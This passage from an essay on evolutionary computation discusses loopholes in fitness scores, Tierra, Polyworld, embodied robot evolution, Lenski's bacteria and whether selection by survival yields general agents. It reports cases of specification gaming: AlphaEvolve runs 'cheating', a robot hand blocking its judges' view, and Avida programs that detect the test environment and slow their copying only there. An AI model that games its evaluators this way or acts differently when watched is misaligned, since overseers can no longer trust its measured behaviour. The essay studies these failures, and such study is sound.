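and any higher score must be false. (For the runs without a checker, Ishibashi and colleagues excluded scores above 3 before reporting the best.) But the bound would not catch a program that lets its circles overlap very slightly and scores 2.64. For that, the evaluator has to check the overlaps properly or somebody has to read the code.

### Patch, restart, repeat

Most designers deal with loopholes by watching what evolves, changing the evaluator and starting again. This usually works in the end. Sims's creatures went on to evolve real ways of moving, and GenProg's users eventually got working repairs. But each change can create another loophole, as Krcah's second formula did. When GenProg's users limited how much processor time a program could use, programs evolved that slept forever, since sleeping uses none.

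People sometimes give up before they fix the score. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own energy model as the score. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Bäuerle and colleagues describe the same cycle among AlphaEvolve's users. One said that experiments that seemed to be doing well were often "cheating". A full run can take days, so one typical participant started with short runs to expose loopholes and launched long ones only later. The team also built a critique agent that looks for known kinds of loophole before a run begins. Participants found it useful, but new loopholes still commonly appeared during runs.

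Patches can also conflict with the need for a score that guides the search. One participant wanted to find the fewest hyperplanes (flat surfaces in a space of many dimensions) that together slice every edge of a figure. Counting only complete solutions gave the search no guidance, so the participant considered partial credit for slicing most of the edges. But an arrangement that slices 99 per cent of the edges may be nothing like one that slices them all. The team suggested partial credit with a heavy penalty for missed edges, but somebody then has to choose the size of the penalty.

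The cycle depends on being able to fail safely. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that a faulty score in a closed simulation wastes only time and computation, whereas a robot that evolves in an office can do damage on its first attempt. He distinguishes loopholes from side effects, in which the agent does what the designer wanted but causes harm along the way, such as a robot that knocks over a vase on the way to its destination. Lehman says that penalising every such harm, though possible in principle, is tedious at best and unrealistic in many cases, because people's idea of an acceptable result depends on a great deal of unstated knowledge.

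### Other ways to judge an agent

People can choose the parents themselves, as Picbreeder's visitors did. They notice at once when a creature has fallen over instead of jumping. But Lehman notes that they get tired and bored, which makes the method hard to scale up. Training a model to predict their choices can help, but the search can then exploit the model's errors. Appearances can also fool people. In one reinforcement learning case, human judges rated a simulated robot hand on how well it grasped an object, and it learned to block their view of the object.

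Designers can also supply examples of what they want and reward results that resemble them. Around 1999, a team that included Peter Bentley evolved dance music by scoring each track on how closely it resembled a set of number-one hits. A musician then picked the best results, and some of the finished tracks did well in clubs. But someone still has to write the measure of resemblance, and the search for Picbreeder's skull, which used such a measure, failed.

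Demonstrations of behaviour also limit the agent to the demonstrator's method. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots that drive towards a light. The textbook solution steers by small corrections to the left and right, but many of their robots reached the light by spinning in loops. Spinning worked at higher speeds, was less affected by differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner, although it looked inefficient. A score for resembling the textbook robot would have penalised spinning.

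A third approach is to use several scores at once. Bentley evolved tables with separate scores for having a flat top, standing upright under a load and being light. One of the designs was built and stayed in use for nearly two decades. An agent that exploits one score may do badly on the others, and Bäuerle and colleagues recommend that software for such searches support this kind of cross-check. It gives only partial protection, because many of these methods keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on every score. A program with an extremely high value on one score can't be beaten on that score, so it always survives, although programs that don't exploit a score can survive beside it. And if no score measures the number of tokens kept, adding more scores for answer quality won't reveal that a program has kept them all.

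### Eggs per hen or eggs per cage

Hen breeding is a popular example of the same score leading to different behaviours, which suggests that the written score alone doesn't cause the unwanted ones. Breeders who select the individual hens that lay the most eggs are said to get aggressive birds that harm their cage-mates, while those who select the cages that lay the most are said to get peaceful ones.

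The arithmetic behind this is sound. Suppose four hens share a cage and each would lay 200 eggs a year if all were peaceful. An aggressive hen takes more of the food and lays 20 more eggs, but she causes each of her cage-mates to lay 30 fewer.

| Aggressive hens in the cage | Eggs from each aggressive hen | Eggs from each peaceful hen | Average for the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 200 | 200 |
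| 1 | 220 | 170 | 182.5 |
| 2 | 190 | 140 | 165 |
| 3 | 160 | 110 | 147.5 |
| 4 | 130 | – | 130 |

The best layer is an aggressive hen among three peaceful ones, and within any mixed cage the aggressive hens lay 50 more eggs than the others. A breeder who picks the best hens therefore spreads aggression until every hen lays 130 eggs, while one who picks the best cages ends up with hens that lay 200. Both breeders select by egg count and differ only in whether they count eggs per hen or per cage.

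The experiment usually cited supports only part of this. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Yearly mortality in the group cages fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent between the second and the sixth generation, but Muir compared these hens with an unselected line, not with hens chosen individually for the same trait. Craig and Muir (1996), a companion paper on the hens' behaviour, also included a commercial strain, but of different ancestry. They describe the selection as being for survival as well as egg production, so the score included both.

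Experiments with robots come closer to testing this. Sara Mitri and her colleagues rewarded small robots, each with a blue light, for finding food and avoiding poison. Under conditions meant to favour altruism, the robots evolved to light up at the food, which guided others to it. Under competition, some robots lit up at the poison instead, after their rivals had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food. Others continued to light up at the food but parked behind it, where other robots couldn't see the light. The task was the same in both settings, but the robots competed to reproduce in different ways.

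The same score can therefore produce helpful or harmful agents. The designer is still partly responsible, because they also choose whether to select individuals or groups. But relaxed selection also selects individuals, since each agent that survives copies itself, and it would favour the aggressive hen unless relatives happened to live close together.

### Worlds without a score

Selection without any written score also surprises people. In 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated world of short computer programs that copy themselves. The copying is imperfect, so mutations occur. When space runs out, the system deletes the oldest programs and those that cause the most errors. Ray expected to spend years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, but a complex ecology appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

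Some of the programs were parasites, which had lost the instructions for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. A shorter program takes fewer steps to copy, so a parasite can reproduce more quickly as long as it has neighbours to use. Programs immune to the parasites then evolved, followed by parasites that got around the immunity. Hyper-parasites captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. Some programs cooperated with others of their kind, and cheats exploited the cooperation.

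Ray was delighted, since he had hoped for an unfamiliar tree of life. A designer who wanted useful agents would consider a population that survives by using other agents' code a failure. The parasites evolved because Tierra's rules let one program run another's instructions and made short programs quicker to copy. Ray had written those rules by hand, but they were not a fitness score.

Larry Yaeger's Polyworld, from the early 1990s, is an even closer parallel to a faulty fitness function. Its agents had small neural networks and could eat, fight and mate. As the story is usually told, moving used energy in an early version but giving birth did not. A lineage evolved that stayed in one place, mated and ate its own offspring, so it hardly needed to look for food. The obvious patch is to subtract the offspring's energy from the parents' energy.

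Karimpanal expects that unwanted behaviour will have to be weeded out, but this can also go wrong. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria in Avida, another world of self-copying programs. Ofria wanted to prevent the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so whenever one mutated, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

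Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. Ofria then made the inputs as varied as in the normal environment. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that speed up copying, so some of them passed the test by luck and copied faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds in the main population and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

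## Does selection by survival alone produce general agents?

The parasites of Tierra and the cannibals of Polyworld do not refute Karimpanal's remedy, because an agent can behave in ways nobody wanted and still be general. A direct test would evolve one population by survival and another by a hand-written fitness function, with equal computation, and compare the resulting agents in unfamiliar conditions. Several teams have evolved populations by survival, but their published results mostly concern survival, population size or variety.

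### Robots that pass on their genomes

*Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents* (Bredeche and Montanier, 2010) introduced mEDEA, a method for robots that must adapt to surroundings their designers cannot describe in advance. Every robot runs the same routine.

1. Load a genome, which lists the weights of a small neural network, and let the network drive for a fixed time.
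2. While driving, broadcast the genome to any robot within a short distance, and store the genomes that others broadcast.
3. When the time is up, delete the old genome, pick one of the stored genomes at random, mutate it slightly and load it.
4. If there are no stored genomes, stand still until another robot comes close enough to supply one.

Nothing in the routine compares robots, yet some genomes spread more than others. If a robot j has stored n_j genomes, each has a 1/n_j chance of being the one it picks. The expected number of copies of genome i in the next generation is therefore

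w_i = Σ 1/n_j

where the sum runs over the robots that received it. A robot that reached three others, holding 2, 4 and 4 genomes, can expect 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1 copy, and a robot that met nobody leaves none. This is implicit fitness written out, and it favours robots that keep moving and meet others. If all N robots meet one another, every list holds N − 1 genomes, every genome can expect exactly one copy, and selection stops.

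Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, tested the method on 100 simulated robots. For the first 75 generations, the robots only had to meet one another. Then the environment changed abruptly, and they also needed food. Each robot used one unit of energy per step, or 400 per generation, and each food item supplied 100. Food grew back more slowly when more robots were active. With 80 active robots, an eaten item took 2,560 steps to return, so the arena's 2,000 items could supply at most 78 units per step, slightly less than the 80 units the robots needed.

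The number of active robots dropped after the change, then recovered as the few genomes that could cope spread through the population. Only 3 of 100 runs ended in extinction, partly because the program recharged robots that had run out of energy. In a separate test, genomes from later generations usually displaced earlier ones when both competed in the conditions they had evolved in.

These results show that a population can adapt without a computed score, but not that its members are general, because the population recovered by evolving further. The sudden change tested the robots in new conditions, and few genomes passed. This is unsurprising, since food had been irrelevant until then, but it means that 75 generations of selection by survival had not prepared most of the robots for moderately different conditions.

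A written score also turned out to help the robots survive. Hart, Steyven and Paechter (2015), in *Improving Survivability in Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms through Explicit Relative Fitness*, had each simulated robot compare its net energy gain δ with that of its neighbours:

f = (δ − neighbours' mean) / neighbours' standard deviation

Each robot used this number to choose among the genomes it had received. After 500 generations, populations that used roulette-wheel selection or always took the best genome had significantly more energy and more active robots than the original mEDEA. Tournaments of two made no significant difference. In other versions, Hart and colleagues kept the random choice but let robots with more energy broadcast more often or farther, which also helped.

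This comparison does not show which method produces more general robots, because the score measured something closely tied to survival and all the tests took place in the same kind of arena. But if using a score can keep robots alive better than the environment's own selection does, dropping the score can reduce survival.

### A threshold instead of a ranking

Minimal-criterion evolution is the tested method closest to relaxed selection. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, describe the criterion as the minimal task that an organism must complete before it is allowed to reproduce. Organisms get no extra reward for exceeding the criterion.

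Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley set a minimum requirement for reproduction in Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures. Before it can reproduce, a creature has to travel to a place whose colours are similar enough to its own. It then settles there and becomes part of the scenery, which gives later creatures new colours to match. The requirement has to be harder than standing still, because otherwise creatures that stood still would soon fill the world.

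Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved mazes together with agents that solve them. Each population set the threshold the other had to meet to reproduce.

1. Start with a few mazes and a few agents that can each solve at least one of them.
2. Take agents from a queue in turn, mutate copies of them and keep each copy that solves at least one current maze.
3. Mutate copies of the mazes in the same way, and keep each new maze that at least one agent can solve.
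4. When a population is full, remove its oldest members.

One run produced a wide range of mazes, along with agents that could solve them. This result demonstrates variety, but the selection rule doesn't directly reward generality, because an agent that solves one maze is as eligible to reproduce as one that solves fifty.

Selection by survival alone may still reward generality indirectly. Suppose that a mutated copy has a one-half chance of keeping each of its parent's abilities, independently of the others. If an agent solves one maze, its offspring pass the threshold of one maze half the time. If it solves three, they pass 87.5 per cent of the time, because they need only one of the three abilities. The second agent's lineage therefore grows faster, even though the program never counts how many mazes an agent solves. Giving the finished agents mazes from a separate run could test whether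 this effect is strong enough to produce agents that can solve new mazes.

Some lineages still outbreed others, as they do under relaxed selection. They can do this by being robust to mutation, or just by relying on a maze that is easy to solve.

### A reward for surviving genes

A third design keeps survival as the goal but lets agents learn to pursue it. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, reward each agent at every step for the copies of its genes that are alive in the population:

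r_i = Σ k(g_i, g_j)

The sum runs over all living agents, including agent i itself, and k is the fraction of genes that two agents share. A living agent whose only relative is a living child with half its genes gets a reward of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. When an agent dies, it also receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist after its death, with later copies counting for less.

A neural network learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Calculating the final reward would normally require running the simulation far into the future, so when an agent dies, the program instead uses the estimates of the agent's surviving relatives, weighted by how closely related they are.

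Abrantes and colleagues tried the method in two versions of a 50-by-50 grid world. Agents eat, move, attack one another and have offspring once they have stored enough food. In the first version, five founding families each carry a single distinctive gene, and every child is an exact copy of its parent. In the second, each agent has 32 genes, and a child inherits half of its genes from each of two parents. Genes do not mutate, and they establish only who is related to whom. Learning shapes the agents' behavior, as evolution would in nature.

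In the first world, they compared the method with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws network weights from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards weights that score well. The CMA-ES score was the number of family members, at first summed over the whole run and later counted only at the end. The learning method produced larger populations, longer lives and more births. When the two best families from each method shared a world, the CMA-ES families quickly died out. They had evolved to sweep across the map in a line, which works well when no other family is there. The second world had too many different genomes for the CMA-ES set-up, so they could not repeat the comparison, but the learning method did improve the survival of the founders' genes there.

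The shared world came closest to testing generality, because each method's families met unfamiliar opponents there. But the main measure was population size in the same worlds where the agents had trained. The learners had also met varied opponents in training, because the program randomly reassigned five behaviours to the five families for each episode. This variety may have helped them as much as the reward did. CMA-ES was not designed for settings where the other agents also change.

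Both methods used a hand-written score. Abrantes and colleagues describe their reward as "given by God", because it comes from outside the agents and is possible only in a simulation. Their experiment therefore concerns what a score should measure and how agents should pursue it, and does not test whether designers can do without one.

### When novelty runs out

Karimpanal expects a simulated world to keep producing new skills, but artificial worlds have a poor record at this. According to an essay on open-endedness published by O'Reilly, even the most sophisticated evolutionary algorithms, including those designed for creative variety, "run out of steam pretty fast". Soros and colleagues wrote that, by 2016, nobody had seen an explosion of complexity like Earth's in an artificial world. In 2021, Miikkulainen and Forrest wrote that evolutionary computation had not produced a major transition,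 such as the one from single cells to multicellular organisms.

Taylor's *Routes to Open-Endedness in Evolutionary Systems* explains why evolution can stall even without a hand-written fitness function. If the world always rewards the same things and agents do not affect one another, the population reaches a local optimum and stays there. Better mutation can help it escape, but once every agent has reached the best possible result, nothing drives further change. Evolution continues only if the conditions for success keep changing, for example because predators improve or organisms alter their surroundings.

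Novelty is hard to measure because mutation constantly produces new genomes that make no difference. Researchers therefore usually count only novelties that matter. One method reduces each genome to the parts that affect fitness and ignores genomes that do not persist long enough. Another, devised by Mark Bedau and colleagues in the 1990s, tracks three quantities: diversity, the rate at which new, lasting types appear, and the average activity per type, which reflects how successfully types persist. Systems in its most open-ended class never stop producing new, lasting types, and their diversity and average activity per type grow without limit.

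No experiment lasts forever, so any claim that a world has stalled is a projection. Wiser, Dolson and colleagues, in *The Boundedness Illusion*, tested such projections in Avida, the world of self-copying programs in which Ofria tried to prevent faster copying. They ran ten populations for 200,000 generations and fitted two curves to the logarithm of fitness, w, over time, t:

w = a·t/(t + b) + 1

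w = (b·t + 1)^a

The first curve, which levels off, fitted better in all ten populations than the second, which slows down but never stops rising. The most common program from each population was then used to start ten new runs of another 200,000 generations. In 17 of these 100 runs, fitness passed the limit predicted by the first curve, in the most extreme case reaching about 24 million times that limit.

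Some apparent stalls are therefore only pauses. But 83 runs stayed below the predicted ceiling, and in five of the ten groups no run exceeded it. The study measured fitness, which can keep rising as programs get better at the same tasks. Wiser and colleagues argue that endless growth in fitness would also produce novelty, but neither fitness nor novelty measures how well the programs would do in another environment.

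The Core War experiments come closer to the evidence Karimpanal needs, because the warriors scored points for outlasting their opponents and became more general, on average, from one round to the next. Survival can therefore be a good criterion for breeding more general agents, at least in a simulated computer. But a program outside the battle calculated the score, and each round introduced a new opponent. The result fits the view that changing conditions encourage generality and gives no reason to think the score kept the warriors from becoming more general.

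### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Biologists have tested selection in which nobody computes a score. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Every day since then, biologists have moved 1 per cent of each culture to a fresh flask, where the population grows a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings, before the next transfer. The main food is a small amount of glucose, and a cell's fitness is how many descendants it leaves. Wiser and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where evolution shows no sign of ending, even in a very simple environment.

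If evolved agents were narrow because of hand-written fitness functions, these bacteria should have kept their ability to live on other foods. Two studies measured whether they did.

| | Cooper and Lenski, 2000 | Leiby and Marx, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Generations on glucose | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Measurement | Respiration on other foods, shown by a dye | Growth rate on other foods |
| Extent of the losses | Widespread | Much more limited, with many gains as well |
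| Lines with high mutation rates | No significantly greater losses | Significantly greater losses |
| Main cause, in their view | Selection | Accumulated mutations |

Vaughn Cooper and Lenski thought that the mutations that improved growth on glucose had directly harmed the ability to use other foods. Most of the losses came early, when helpful mutations were spreading fastest. If the losses had come from the decay of unused genes, they should have built up steadily, and lines that mutated faster should have lost more.

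Nicholas Leiby and Christopher Marx found that the fast-mutating lines had lost more, but many of the apparent losses disappeared when they measured growth instead of respiration. Growth is the more direct measure of how well a bacterium can live on a food. They also took their samples later, when the fast-mutating lines had had more time to decay, which could explain part of the disagreement about causes.

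Both causes can operate at once. All twelve populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose within the first 2,000 generations. In 2001, Cooper and colleagues traced this loss to deletions that happened unusually often and also gave the bacteria an advantage of 1 to 2 per cent on glucose.

Even without a hand-written fitness function, selection removes abilities that hinder reproduction, and mutation erodes abilities that don't affect it. Both mechanisms are described in the discussion of the Price equation.

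The bacteria also count against the claim that optimisation inevitably reduces generality. After 50,000 generations on glucose, many lines grew better than their ancestor on foods they had never been given. One population evolved the ability to eat citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally cannot do. This took more than 30,000 generations, although the growth medium had contained citrate from the start. A narrow environment can produce narrow organisms, but how narrow they become depends on which abilities share the same machinery.

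### The case for a richer world

Karimpanal could fairly object that a flask of glucose is very different from the world he has in mind, which has many foods, predators and rivals.

Experiments with varied conditions support him. In 1997 Xavier Reboud and Graham Bell published a study of *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga that can live on light or, in the dark, on dissolved food. Populations kept only in the light or only in the dark became specialised, while those that alternated between the two evolved into generalists. Rees Kassen reviewed such selection experiments in 2002 and found that the range of conditions organisms tolerate generally evolves to match the range they experience.

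This evidence concerns conditions the organisms had already met. An alga that does well in both light and dark after alternating between them has done well on its own test conditions, the set S. Its performance in salty water would be a better measure of generality. None of the populations had a hand-written fitness function, so the experiments varied only the conditions. They therefore support Karimpanal's case for a varied world more than his case against fitness functions.

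Implicit fitness has one advantage in a rich world: agents that compete, feed on one another or alter their surroundings keep changing the conditions for the others, and no author has to plan the changes. A hand-written fitness function can also reward competition, as in Core War, and a program can generate new terrain under a fixed reward, as in POET, but in both cases a person decided beforehand what could vary.

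Taylor thinks that simulations fall short partly because most have "very impoverished" environments. Real objects have many properties, and a part that evolved for one purpose may be useful for another. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before they were used for flight. Simulated parts usually have only the few properties that a programmer gave them, so few new uses can evolve. Taylor suggests giving virtual worlds richer laws, or letting them draw on outside resources such as the internet.

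Even in a richer world, a designer would have to solve a problem that Miikkulainen and Forrest describe. Survival is often too weak a signal for an evolutionary algorithm to make progress, because it carries so little information about what an agent did well or badly. In nature, huge populations and very long periods of time make up for weak signals. A designer with limited computing power faces the bootstrap problem again, and may need the same remedies as with a hand-written fitness function.

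The reply may explain why existing simulations failed, but it does not show that richer ones would succeed. The remedy is also hard to refute, because a defender can blame any failure on a world that was not rich enough. To avoid this, the defender would have to say in advance how rich the world must be and which new conditions its agents should be able to handle.

### Writing a score into the world

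Someone has to build that world, and its rules determine which agents leave offspring. Taylor makes this explicit by writing evaluation as a function:

(lifetime, offspring, mates) = E_L(p, c_a, c_b)

Here p is the organism's body and behaviour, c_a its physical surroundings, c_b the other organisms around it, and L the laws of the world. Nobody chose L in nature, but in a simulation a programmer writes both L and the starting surroundings. The programmer therefore strongly influences what E_L rewards, even if the code contains no variable called fitness.

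In the Avida study, programs reproduced by copying themselves, so their fitness was implicit. But the experimenters had listed 77 logic tasks and rewarded programs for performing each one up to ten times. The reward was extra processing time, which let the programs reproduce faster. Someone writing a fitness function for those tasks could have used much the same list.

A builder can also reward a behaviour without meaning to. Bredeche and colleagues put a "sun" in their arena, which the robots could sense but which gave them no energy or other benefit. In a sample of runs with different population sizes and broadcasting ranges, robots evolved to gather at the sun in 59 per cent of cases. The rule for reproducing made meetings valuable, and a place that every robot can find is a good place to meet and pass on genomes.

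When they repeated the experiment with 20 real robots, the arena was so small that a robot could meet nearly all the others, which would have removed selection. They therefore let each robot store only the first 17 genomes it received, which restored some selection and favoured robots that met others quickly. They also gave a random new genome to any robot that had been inactive for five generations. These rules are sensible engineering, but they also mean that the experimenters helped decide which robots reproduced.

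Small details of a simulated world can affect which behaviors evolve as much as the main rule does. In the grid world of Abrantes and colleagues, agents could live to 50 but stopped being fertile at 40, and an attacker received half of its victim's stored food. Old agents eventually let younger relatives kill and eat them, and families became smaller when the program blocked these attacks. The reward for surviving genes made this sacrifice worthwhile only because of the settings for fertility, lifespan and food. For example, if attackers had received no food, an old agent's death would not have fed its relatives.

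A designer who wants a robot to cope with wet floors faces the same decisions when selection is by survival alone as when writing a fitness function. The designer has to include wet floors in the world, which is a choice of test conditions, and decide how much falling on them reduces the robot's chances of reproducing.
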